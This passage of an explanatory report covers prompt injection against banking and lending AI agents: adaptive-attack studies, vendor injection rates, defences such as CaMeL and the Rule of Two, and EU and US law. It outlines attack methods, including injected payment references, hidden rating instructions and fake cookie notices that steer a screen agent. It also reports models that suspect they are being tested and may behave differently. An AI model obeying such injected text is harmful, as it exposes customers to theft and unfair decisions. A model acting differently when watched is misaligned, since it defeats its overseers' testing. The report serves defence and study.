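Nasr and colleagues also held an online contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected group of tasks and defences, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one contestant succeeded in every case. Each contestant was not necessarily better than the software, since the group had hundreds of people trying. A bank with a public chatbot faces a similar risk, because many people can attack it and only one needs to succeed.

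These rates don't predict how often attacks would succeed against a working bank, because the researchers assumed almost unlimited computing power. In the tests of filters, their software also received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which a fraudster normally wouldn't have. They wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, not how many resources it would take. Some of the 12 defences protect against jailbreaks rather than injection. The team considers filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers but found that combining several did not solve the problem.

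### An attacker with six rounds and little information

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a more ordinary attacker could do the same. This attacker can't see inside the model or the defence, and doesn't know which defence is in place. It only learns whether an attack has worked, as a thief would by counting the payments that arrive.

A language model helps the attacker by reading a ranked list of earlier attempts, analyzing why some did better than others and writing a new one. After six rounds, the software keeps the best text. The same text has to work on different users' requests, since someone who plants an instruction in a hotel review or payment record can't know what users will ask.

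The researchers tested ten defences on five models. These are some of the results for agents that ran on GPT-4o-mini.

| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard, a filter | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| Protect AI's filter | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter, which removes injected text | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT, which restricts the agent's actions | 2.6% | 6.4% |

Six rounds of rewriting got attacks past PIGuard in more than a quarter of cases, although it looks like a complete solution when tested only on the fixed attack. The better-equipped attackers in *The Attacker Moves Second* got past it in 71% of cases. The two studies used different set-ups, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but one would expect success rates to rise in this order as attackers put in more effort.

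A low success rate can also be due more to the model than to the defence. The fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence. Any product tested on that model would appear to stop almost everything, so a buyer needs to see the success rate both with and without the product.

Protection again reduced the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed. PIGuard and Protect AI's filter lowered it by between a quarter and a half, because they also removed text the agent needed. With DRIFT, an agent on Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 45.6% of ordinary tasks instead of 70.2%. Some other designs that limit an agent's actions, whatever text it reads, resisted adaptive attacks well with a smaller drop in completed tasks. One of them, Progent, allowed 7.7% of adaptive attacks on GPT-4o-mini and lowered task completion by at most seven percentage points on any model.

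The wording of the user's request also made a large difference. Ma and colleagues sorted requests by how much they left for outside text to determine. A request to change an address to a stated new one leaves nothing open. If the user asks the model to pay the bill in a certain file, the file determines the amount and the payee. If the user asks it to do everything on an online to-do list, anyone who can edit the list can choose even which actions the model takes.

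With no defence, the fixed attack succeeded on GPT-4o-mini in 87.5% of cases where the user left the action open, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the other two types. Against PIGuard, the adaptive attack succeeded in 54.2% of the open cases and 17.3% of the fully specified ones. When an agent takes its tasks from a document, an attacker can add the injected task as one more item on the list, where it doesn't look like an attempt to override anyone's instructions. Customers who tell a payment agent to "deal with my bills" therefore take a larger risk than those who name the payee and the amount, even with the same model and filter.

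### Rates for the models of late 2026

Developers have begun to publish injection rates for their own models, often with results for repeated attempts, and these show progress. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, in which a single attempt at a strong attack succeeded against Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, 4.7% of the time. The rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% and 99%. Retries up to the tenth attempt therefore raised the success rate nearly as much as independent attempts would have, while later ones raised it much less.

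Gray Swan's figures for summer 2026 are far lower. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a passage from Anthropic's system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model. Single attack attempts against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. The next table shows how often attackers succeeded within 15 attempts at indirect injection.

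| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 20.8% |

An outside firm designed this benchmark, but the figures come from the company whose models did best on it. Other developers' models may also have improved less on this test than on the tests those developers use themselves.

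For a bank, the success rate within 15 attempts is more useful than the rate for one. A fraudster who wants to send an injected payment reference to thousands of customers can first open an account at the same bank and try different texts on its assistant. Once one works there, it will probably work on many other customers, because they use the same model with the same instructions.

OpenAI's recent results depend heavily on the test. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models already scored so high on the commonly used robustness tests that these could no longer reveal further progress. OpenAI therefore trained a model called GPT-Red to attack other models, learn from their responses and try again. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI’s GPT-Red Automates Prompt Injection Testing to Harden GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), training against GPT-Red helped GPT-5.6 Sol fail one-sixth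 as often as GPT-5.5 on a benchmark of direct injection. The two models score almost the same on Gray Swan's test of indirect injection.

Training against one attacker may not protect a model well against others, or the training may have helped more with direct attacks than with indirect ones. Newer figures fit the second explanation. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones in OpenAI's October results, or about one failure in 10,000 compared with one in 35. A model that reads payslips or payment references is exposed mainly to indirect injections.

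GPT-Red has also attacked Andon Labs' vending machine agent, which handles real sales. After practising in a simulation, it achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50, getting the agent to order a new $100 item for the same price, and cancelling another customer's order. The agent was one small system, but the result shows that an adaptive attacker can manipulate a business agent's prices and orders in 2026.

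An attacker who talks to a chatbot directly can adapt within a single conversation. Cisco, a network equipment and security company, compared single messages with longer conversations on 15 models from five developers. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that the success rate rose from 2.7% with single messages to 24.7% in longer conversations against GPT-5.4, and from 3.6% to 16.2% against Claude Opus 4.6. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the lowest rate in longer conversations, at about 8%, although it did relatively badly on single messages.

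Despite SC Media's headline, many of these attacks seem to have been jailbreaks, since Cisco's categories include hate speech and specialised advice. The rates therefore don't measure how often someone could persuade a bank's assistant to make a payment. But the tests show that a model can refuse a request and then comply a few messages later, which matters for account recovery and customer support.

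### Why one model has several rates

The software around a model can change how often attacks on it succeed as much as a new version does. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model controlled a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases. Additional safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

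Opus 5 did much better as a browser agent. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios when two extra protections were on, one that scans incoming text and another that blocks dangerous actions. Without them, attacks succeeded 3.7% of the time against Opus 5 and only 0.93% of the time against Sonnet 5, although Sonnet 5 did worse than Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark.

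The headline overstates the result. If we treat the scenarios as independent trials, a system that fails 2.3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 129. The protections are also part of Anthropic's own products. A bank that builds an assistant on Opus 5 would have to add and test its own protections, and its failure rate might be closer to 3.7% or to a rate nobody has measured.

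Whether the attackers adapted their attacks is often harder to find out than the success rate. GPT-Red adapts by design, and an Anthropic system card has included tests with adaptive attackers and a live bug bounty, which pays outsiders for successful attacks. But fifteen attempts on a benchmark could be fifteen revisions of one text or fifteen different prewritten texts, and a determined attacker would keep trying after fifteen.

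PromptArmor claims that attacks succeeded against leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, in *FrontierBreach*, its benchmark of long business tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor works in AI security and benefits from such findings, but the claim is a reason not to assume that models with low attack success rates on other tests are immune.

The published evidence on the newest models is less detailed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it describes. It adds that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. In tests without the usual safeguards, Opus 5.5 also refused malicious requests from its own users less often than any other model in the comparison. A model can evidently get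 better at resisting text in a document while getting worse at resisting a dishonest user, and a recovery chatbot like Meta's needs to resist dishonest users.

Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 and its sister model, Fable 5.2, voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A model could easily suspect that a simulated bank with invented customers is a test, so a low attack success rate there might partly reflect caution that the model would not show with real customers.

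## Designs that limit what a deceived model can do

Even Claude Opus 5, the most resistant model in Gray Swan's comparison, failed within 15 attempts in 2% of cases. A bank that uses such a model should expect someone to deceive the model eventually, and should decide beforehand what a deceived model can do. This decision matters even without an attacker. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an article for software developers, points out that an agent can do by mistake anything it can do at a user's request.

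### Four limits outside the model

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task needs. An assistant that answers questions about spending needs to read one customer's transactions but not to add payees. If it has no function for adding payees, instructions hidden in a payment reference cannot make it add one. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) recommends that an agent never have more access than the person it serves, and less where possible. A password or token alone does not enforce these limits. According to OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what it may do there.

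Deterministic checks can then block particular instances of a permitted action, such as a payment above a set limit. They work best inside the function that performs the action, so that the action can't be performed without them.

A fixed output format restricts what a model can pass on. If the model that reads a payslip can return only a number, an instruction in the payslip can't reach the next model. Software can enforce the format by blocking every token that would break it as the model writes. The output can still be false, however. Snyk's attacker got a false rating from a model that could answer with only one of three words.

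A person can confirm an action through a channel the attacker does not control, such as a banking app on a separate phone that shows the payee and the amount. A confirmation inside the chat is much weaker, because a deceived model may write the description that the person approves.

### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

CaMeL ("Capabilities for Machine Learning") combines several of these limits in one system. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, presented the system, and *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Suppose a customer asks a bank's agent to pay a plumber's invoice.

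1. A "privileged" model reads the customer's request and nothing else. It writes a short program that opens the invoice, finds the account number and the amount, and makes the payment.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. Only the interpreter can use the bank's tools.
3. To get the account number and amount, the interpreter calls a "quarantined" model, which reads the invoice but has no tools.
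4. The interpreter stores the two values with tags that record where each came from and who may read it. The privileged model never sees the values.
5. Before the payment, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that the developers wrote in advance. It examines the tool, the values and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny".

If the invoice also contains an instruction to transfer the customer's savings, the quarantined model may follow it, but the most it can do is return a wrong account number or amount. The program makes only one payment, and nothing in the invoice can add a second.

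The attacker can still try to redirect a payment that the customer did request. In one test by Ma and colleagues, a false bill named the attacker's account as the new destination for payments. The bill contained no sentence that read as an instruction, so it got past the PIGuard filter and the agent paid. CaMeL's tags are meant to stop this kind of attack. A policy can require the account number to come from the customer or a list of saved payees, and the interpreter then rejects a number from the bill.

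The tags also stay with a value when a model rewrites it. In an example from *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical model of such agents, the quarantined model extracts a recipient's address from an email into a structured record. The address is still marked as untrusted, so extracting it does not make it acceptable to the policy.

But the same policy also blocks an honest plumber's account number, because that number comes from an invoice too. The customer then has to type the number or confirm it separately, which is work the agent was supposed to save.

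### The cost in completed tasks

Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective of ten defences overall. If its policies are correct, rewording an injection does not help an attacker, because the policies depend on where a value came from. However, CaMeL also caused the largest drop in completed tasks on four of the five models.

Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks for agents, without any attacks.

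| Type of task | Tasks | Completed with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Email, calendar and files | 40 | 28 |
| Travel | 20 | 9 |
| Banking | 16 | 6 |
| Workplace chat | 21 | 6 |
| All | 97 | 49 |

With CaMeL, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 21 of 57 travel, banking and chat tasks, or about 37%. The team that ran this test did not run the model without a defence, but Ma and colleagues did, and it completed 70.2% of the same tasks. The two teams used different set-ups, so the gap of 33 percentage points is only a rough estimate of how much CaMeL reduces task completion.

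Some of the failures came from poor planning, which would probably happen less with a stronger model. Others came from the policies. Both CaMeL and the extended version built by Nikolaou and colleagues blocked the plan in six of the 16 banking tasks, even when there was no attack. Ma and colleagues found that in 11 of the 16 banking requests, a detail such as the amount or payee has to be looked up in a file or an earlier transaction. A policy that accepts these details only from the customer has to refuse many honest requests.

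Plans can also fail for lack of information. *SPA* (2026), which proposes a related design for agents that keep working across several requests, describes two ways this can happen when a planner does not see which tools are installed: the planner may ask for a function that no available tool provides, or the user's request may be too vague to determine which function is needed.

CaMeL scored far worse on AgentDyn, a more open-ended benchmark. The benchmark's developers found that agents with CaMeL completed no tasks, according to Ma and colleagues. Ma and colleagues left CaMeL out of their AgentDyn tests because developers would have had to write extensive policies for each set of tasks. That work is a serious obstacle for a general assistant that customers ask to "deal with my bills", but less of one for a bank that repeats a few procedures thousands of times a day, since its developers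 could write the policies once.

### Later versions and first products

CaMeL's policies examine one action at a time, but some of a lender's rules concern the order of several actions. It should never pay out a loan before verifying the applicant's income, for example. CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks such rules before the plan starts. It converts the program into a map of every path the program could take, and another program searches the map for a path that breaks a rule. The lender's rule would be written as

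AG(pay_out ⇒ verification_called).

"A" means on every path and "G" means at every point, so the plan must always call the verification before it pays out. If a path breaks this rule, the software shows that path to the planning model, which can repair the plan before any tool runs.

In a test with seven unsafe plans for a computer security team's agent, CaMeLoT caught all seven and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers deliberately chose rules that CaMeL can't easily express, so the test shows what the extension adds but provides little evidence about overall security. The advance check also can't determine whether the applicant will pass the verification, so CaMeL's own policies still have to check the result when it arrives.

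Microsoft has begun to build a related method into products. Its software labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. When an answer draws on two documents, only people who could read both may read the answer. If an assistant compares two applicants' files, the permitted readers are

{officer, applicant 1} ∩ {officer, applicant 2} = {officer},

so the software can show the comparison to the loan officer but not send it to either applicant. This would stop an applicant who politely asks a lender's agent to compare their income with a colleague's. The method is experimental in GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding assistant, where it covers only some tools. It also comes with Microsoft Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents.

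Agents that work through a screen are harder to protect, including those that log in to a bank's website with a customer's password. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) had the planner write the whole plan before anything appeared on the screen. The planner had to allow for every notice or error that might come up, so the plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with four for AgentDojo. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on a test of computer tasks.

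Agents that followed an approved plan were still vulnerable to what Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. Suppose the plan has a branch for closing cookie notices. An attacker places a fake notice inside an advertisement, the model that reads the screen reports it as real, and the agent clicks through to the attacker's website without departing from the plan. Policies are of little help because a click may log a customer in or delete a file, depending on where it lands. A payment request that names a payee and an amount is much easier to check, which is another reason for banks to give agents a separate interface instead of letting them use the website.

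### Six patterns and the Rule of Two

Developers can use CaMeL's main idea without implementing the whole system. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They describe six design patterns that follow this principle to different degrees.

| Pattern | How it works | What injected text can still do |
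|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Get the wrong action picked from the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads outside data | Change the content of a planned action, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, which other software combines | Change the answer about its own document |
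| Dual model | One model plans, and another without tools reads untrusted text | Change a value that the planner uses without seeing it |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a program, as in CaMeL | Change a value in the program |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's message before the model writes its reply | Affect the earlier step, such as a database search |

The researchers think general-purpose agents are unlikely to give reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models. They advise developers to build agents for particular jobs and to combine several patterns.

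Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) states that, within one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it can process untrustworthy inputs, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate with the outside. If it needs all three, a person must approve its actions or the developer must provide another reliable form of validation. An agent that reads invoices, sees the customer's accounts and makes payments has all three.

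An assistant that reads payment references and account data but can only reply to the customer satisfies the rule, yet it can still show a false login request, as bunq's did. Meta states that the rule does not sufficiently protect against less serious outcomes, such as misinformation in an answer, but in a banking app that misinformation can be the first step of a theft.

The exception for reliable validation also depends on how well the validation is built. Meta's own recovery chatbot, announced about five months after the rule, had all three properties and relied on an address check that did not work. A chatbot with such a check still complies with the rule on paper.

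### Account recovery without a new address

CaMeL would have done little for account recovery, because its designers treat the user's request as trusted. That suits a customer who has logged in, but someone asking for a password reset may be trying to steal the account. The action selector fits better. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a customer service chatbot that directs users to the settings page to change a password instead of changing it for them. A recovery service for people who can't log in could work the same way.

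1. The person describes the problem in the chat. The model returns one action from a short list, such as "start reset" or "pass to staff", and the username.
2. Ordinary code checks that the account exists and has not reached its daily limit of resets. The chat shows the same reply in every case, so an attacker learns nothing from it.
3. The reset function accepts a username and no other information. It looks up the email address on file and sends the link there.
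4. The link opens a normal web page outside the chat, where the owner sets a new password and supplies the second factor if the account has one.
5. Code notifies the owner through every other contact on file.

An attacker who fully controls the model can make it send the real owner unwanted reset links, up to the daily limit. The attacker can also make it say false things in the attacker's own chat, which harms nobody else. Neither action gives the attacker access to the account.

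Step 3 provides no way to enter a new address. This is safer than accepting one and checking it, because a developer who forgot the check could expose the account.

Owners who have lost access to their registered mailbox need a separate recovery procedure, and attackers will concentrate on it. The service could require proof through another registered contact or have trained staff examine identity documents. It could also wait several days before accepting the new address and tell the old contacts how to object. The model may collect the documents, but it should not decide whether they are genuine. The delay will annoy honest users, and it is easier to justify for an account that holds money than for one that holds holiday photos. These measures do not help if the thief already controls the registered mailbox.

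### A loan decision made by a fixed rule

For lending, the map-reduce pattern can handle the documents and ordinary code can make the decision. Suppose an applicant earns £2,500 a month, already repays £300 on other debts, and wants a loan that costs £800 a month.

1. A model without tools reads each document separately. From the payslip it may return only a monthly income, an employer and a date, each in a fixed format.
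2. Code rejects anything that breaks the format and labels the remaining values as unverified claims by the applicant.
3. Code asks an independent source for the same facts, such as the employer or the bank that receives the salary. It finds the employer's contact details in a public register, since the applicant could have put a friend's number on the payslip.
4. If the two incomes differ by more than a small margin, the case goes to a member of staff.
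5. Otherwise, a fixed rule uses the verified income. If the lender allows repayments of up to 35% of income, the calculation is (300 + 800) / 2,500 = 44%, and the rule refuses the loan.
6. After an approval, separate code pays the money only to an account that the lender has confirmed as the applicant's.

With a forged income of £4,500, the same rule would give about 24% and approve the loan. Most of the protection against forgery comes from step 3. Dang documents a demonstration lending system that separates the model from the decision but lacks this step. Its model can talk to customers but can't write to the application record, run the decision or record a customer's consent merely by claiming that the customer agreed. Fixed code calculates eligibility, price and approval from the record. According to Dang, an instruction typed into the employer's name field could at worst produce a confusing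 reply. But if the income in the record is false, the code will produce the wrong result even though its calculation is correct.

The next table shows how the full procedure would handle several attempts to influence it.

| What the applicant submits | What the model may do | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| A payslip with a false salary of £4,500 | Copy the figure | The independent source gives £2,500, and staff examine the case |
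| A hidden order to approve the loan | Return a wrong figure | The comparison catches it, because the model has no way to approve |
| A request to open a colleague's file | Agree to do so | Nothing happens, because the model can't open files |
| A moving letter about past missed payments | Summarise it | The fixed rule ignores it |

### When the applicant's words are the evidence

The letter in the last row may be true and relevant. A lender may want to know that a customer missed three payments because of a hospital stay, or whether a new company's business plan makes sense. In such cases the answer legitimately depends on the applicant's own text, and someone has to judge it.

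Separation still prevents the letter from causing the system to open another customer's file or send money, but it can't keep the letter from affecting the model's judgement, which is the letter's purpose. CaMeL would label the model's rating of the letter as untrusted. If the lender's policy refuses all untrusted ratings, an honest customer's letter won't be fairly considered. If the policy accepts them, an injected instruction to give the top rating can work.

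Beurer-Kellner and colleagues find the same limit in CV screening. When a separate model scores each CV, a dishonest candidate can't make it mark down the others, but the candidate's own CV can still get a higher score than it deserves. The researchers point out that a particularly good-looking CV would have the same effect. This comparison understates the risk a little, because an employer can check a false degree, but a hidden instruction to the model contains no claim to check. If the ranking has only ten places, moving one candidate into it also pushes another out.

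A lender can rely less on how persuasive the applicant's letter is by checking its claims with outside sources, for example by asking the hospital to confirm the dates. It can also limit what happens if the model accepts the explanation. The model might be allowed to pause one payment of £250 or send the file to a specialist, but never to cancel a debt of £9,000. An applicant who deceived the model would then gain only a month's delay or a conversation with a specialist who can ask questions.

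Some decisions still require judgement under these designs, such as whether a business plan is good. If the stakes are too high for a cap, a person usually decides.

### What the human reviewer sees

Human approval protects an account only if the reviewer is paying attention. Microsoft writes that reviewers become less vigilant when approval is routine, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions. Meta gives the example of a user who blindly confirms a warning. None of these sources measures how often this happens in banks, but a heavy workload makes it plausible. An officer who has to approve 1,000 payments in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has 27 seconds for each. If one payment in 1,000 is an attack, the officer sees about 999 harmless payments for each attack.

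Ordinary code can approve payments that stay within set limits and whose payee and amount come from trusted sources. If this leaves 30 of 1,000 payments for an officer to review, the officer can spend 15 minutes on each in a 7.5-hour day. Nobody reviews the other 970, so the limits have to be low enough for the bank to bear the loss when a rule is wrong.

What the reviewer sees on the screen matters as much as the time. A loan officer who reads only the model's summary may approve what the attacker wanted. Even the full text can mislead: Beurer-Kellner and colleagues mention emails that carry private data in invisible characters, and computer commands whose effect an ordinary user can't judge.

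Code should fill in the important facts in an approval message directly from the proposed action. A customer might quickly approve "Pay the plumber's invoice?", but "Pay £1,840 to an account you have never paid before, using a number from an email attachment?" gives them a reason to stop. Microsoft likewise suggests that approval messages show where untrusted data came from and who would gain access to private information.

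The reviewer also needs an independent source for the answer. The customer can phone the plumber on a number from an earlier job, and the loan officer can call the employer's switchboard. Without such a source, the model's advice can tip the decision. According to research that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues cite, lay users often rely too much on a computer's suggestions, while experts often ignore good ones. A lender could have its officers record their own view of a file before they see the model's recommendation.

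## What law and supervisors require

Very few rules prohibit lenders or banks from using language models in their decisions. Most legal duties depend on what the model helps to decide. Many concern accuracy, records or human oversight, and a company can meet these duties even if its model follows instructions from unauthorized people. The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes a model that assesses a borrower's creditworthiness as high-risk, but not a chatbot that can give someone else access to the borrower's account.

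### Lending models on the EU's high-risk list

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. According to a Bank of Finland presentation, the entry for lending covers AI systems that evaluate individuals' creditworthiness or establish their credit score, except those used to detect financial fraud. The Act's preamble, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, reflects concern about unfair lending more than about dishonest applicants. It explains that a credit score affects access to housing, electricity and telephone services and can perpetuate discrimination.

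On 19 May 2026, the European Commission published draft guidelines on the list, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). The guidelines will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give authoritative interpretations of the Act. The Commission's *Essential Services*, a help page for companies, gives examples.

| Tool | High-risk? | Reason |
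|---|---|---|
| A model that turns income and payment history into a score to support a loan decision | Yes | It evaluates a person's creditworthiness |
| A credit agency's score that a different company uses | Yes | The scorer and the decision-maker need not be the same company |
| A chatbot that helps applicants fill in the form | No | It takes no part in the assessment |
| A model that values the house offered as security | No | It assesses the property, not the person |
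| A system that monitors existing loans for signs of default | No | The lender uses it only for internal risk control |

The form-filling chatbot is not on the list, even if it tells applicants how a particular answer would affect their chances. Honest applicants would find that useful, but someone could also use it to test false figures before submitting any.

A model that only extracts data may fall under the list's exemption for narrow procedural or preparatory tasks. In the Commission's closest example, which concerns health benefits, a model that summarises medical reports is exempt if the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. By analogy, a model that reads payslips might be exempt if a loan officer also opens the payslip. The argument is much weaker if the extracted income is compared directly with a threshold that decides the loan. The exemption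 never covers profiling, which includes automated evaluation of a person's economic situation.

The law firm William Fry's *High risk AI in financial services* explains that the fraud exception covers only a separate system with its own purpose. A system for assessing credit stays on the high-risk list even if it can also help detect fraud. A lender that buys a detector for forged payslips would therefore have to meet the high-risk requirements for its credit model but not for the detector, even though the detector is the part that has to withstand forgers.

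### What Article 15 requires from December 2027

Article 15 of the Act, the provision closest to this subject, requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their life, and to resist "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned training data and "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". White text that instructs a model to rate its author "Excellent" fits that description well, although the Article does not name prompt injection.

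Applicants seem to count as unauthorised third parties when they change how a lender's model judges their documents, even though the lender invited them to send those documents. The lender authorised them only to submit evidence.

A forged salary is a harder case because a model that copies £4,500 from a forged payslip has read the document correctly, and the forger has exploited no flaw in the software. Older lending law sets a clearer duty. The EU's 2014 mortgage directive requires lenders to verify an applicant's information, using independently verifiable documents where necessary, and the 2023 consumer credit directive contains a similar rule. Both directives apply whether a clerk or a model reads the payslip.

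Article 15 sets no maximum attack success rate. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must state in its instructions what level of robustness and cybersecurity it has tested. If the provider tested only known attacks, a lender can learn little from the stated level about how well the system would resist an adaptive attacker. Technical standards are supposed to make the duty more precise, but they are late.

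The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed the high-risk duties, citing missing standards and slow preparations by national authorities. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties were due to apply. For credit assessment and the other uses in Annex III, National Law Review (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027. Systems already in use on that date are largely exempt until their design changes significantly, so a lender that launches a model before that date may not owe these duties for some time afterwards.

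### The SCHUFA ruling

European data protection law gives borrowers some rights against automated scoring. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company may not rely solely on automated processing to make decisions that significantly affect a person, unless a contract requires it, a law permits it or the person explicitly consents. If the company uses the contract or consent exception, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

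The Court of Justice extended this protection in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If only the refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA could argue that it had just supplied a number, while the lender could argue that it had not calculated the score.

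The same reasoning would probably apply to a loan officer who signs whatever a language model recommends. Article 22 gives the applicant a right to human review, but it does not require the model to resist manipulation, and an applicant who has manipulated the model into an approval will not ask for a review.

Article 32 of the GDPR does address attackers. It requires security appropriate to the risk, including regular tests of whether the safeguards work. It covers personal data in any system, so it already applies to credit models. Like Article 15 of the AI Act, it leaves the company and the regulator to argue about how much security is appropriate.

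### Reasons for a refusal in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require American lenders to give refused applicants the specific principal reasons for the refusal or tell them that they can ask for these. A lender normally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to do this. Telling applicants that they failed to reach the required score is not enough. The official commentary on Regulation B adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered.

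An applicant who manipulates a lender's model usually wants an approval, and approvals require no reasons. But bank statements also contain payment references that other people wrote. Suppose someone with a grudge sends an applicant one cent, with a reference that makes the model rate the applicant "Poor". When the software prompts the model for a reason, the output is that the applicant's income is too low.

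A notice that repeated this answer would not satisfy the duty, even if the lender honestly believed it, because the income did not cause the refusal. Regulation B excuses some inadvertent errors, including electronic ones, if the lender had procedures reasonably designed to avoid them. It is unclear whether a court would count an error caused by an injected instruction among these, but a lender that had never tested for such instructions would have a weak case.

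The result changes if the injected text alters only an extracted figure. If the model returns a monthly income of $500 for someone who earns $5,000, and a fixed rule then refuses the loan, "income insufficient for the amount requested" correctly describes the factor that decided the case. The notice would probably comply, although the refusal is wrong. It would also give the applicant a fact to dispute, which is a practical advantage of using a fixed rule instead of the model to make the decision.

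The explanation must therefore be true, whether or not anyone attacked the system. The model that turned down a badly written application but cited the credit score would have given its lender an unlawful notice. European law is similar. In 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet's Austrian business, the Court of Justice held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to a person's data. A plausible explanation written afterwards by a language model would not meet that test.

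### A chatbot that can send reset links

Meta's recovery chatbot could let a stranger into someone else's account, but it almost certainly falls outside the AI Act's list of high-risk uses in Annex III. None of the list's eight areas covers access to an online account. The "essential services" area covers only public benefits, credit, life and health insurance, and emergency calls. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) describe the Act's other route to high-risk status, which covers AI in products subject to EU safety legislation, such as machinery.

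Adding a video selfie would probably not change this, because Annex III excludes biometric systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* also says, in its overview of the draft guidelines, that identification in which a person consciously participates is outside the high-risk list.

Article 15 will therefore not protect account owners from such a chatbot, even after December 2027. The company has to tell users that they are dealing with an AI system, but this disclosure does not prevent theft. For users in the EU, the most relevant binding rule is Article 32 of the GDPR, which requires security appropriate to the risk. A reset function that sends links to any address a stranger types is hard to reconcile with that requirement.

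The American standards agency NIST gives far more exact instructions in its digital identity guidelines, SP 800-63-4, published in 2025. They bind federal agencies and are voluntary for companies such as Meta. They recognise four ways to recover an account:

- a recovery code that the owner saved earlier;
- a code that the service sends to an address already confirmed as the owner's;
- help from a contact whom the owner nominated in advance;
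- a repeat of the original identity check.

Neither a persuasive conversation nor a familiar location is accepted as proof for account recovery. Meta's chatbot would have failed the requirement for a confirmed address, because it sent the recovery code to an address the attacker had just supplied. An account with two-factor login needs stronger proof, such as two codes obtained in different ways, or one code and a login factor the owner still has. The service must also notify the owner of every recovery.

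These requirements are meant to stop impostors, so they require resistance to deliberate manipulation. They also work without anyone having to judge the model. The guidelines also call for organisations to document their use of AI in identity systems, but documentation alone would not have protected the Instagram accounts.

The EU's 2015 payment services directive (PSD2) requires banks to use strong customer authentication when a customer logs in to a payment account online, starts an electronic payment or takes any other remote action that carries a risk of fraud. The customer must provide two of three kinds of evidence: something only they know, something only they have, or a physical characteristic. The two must be independent, so that a thief who obtains one does not get the other.

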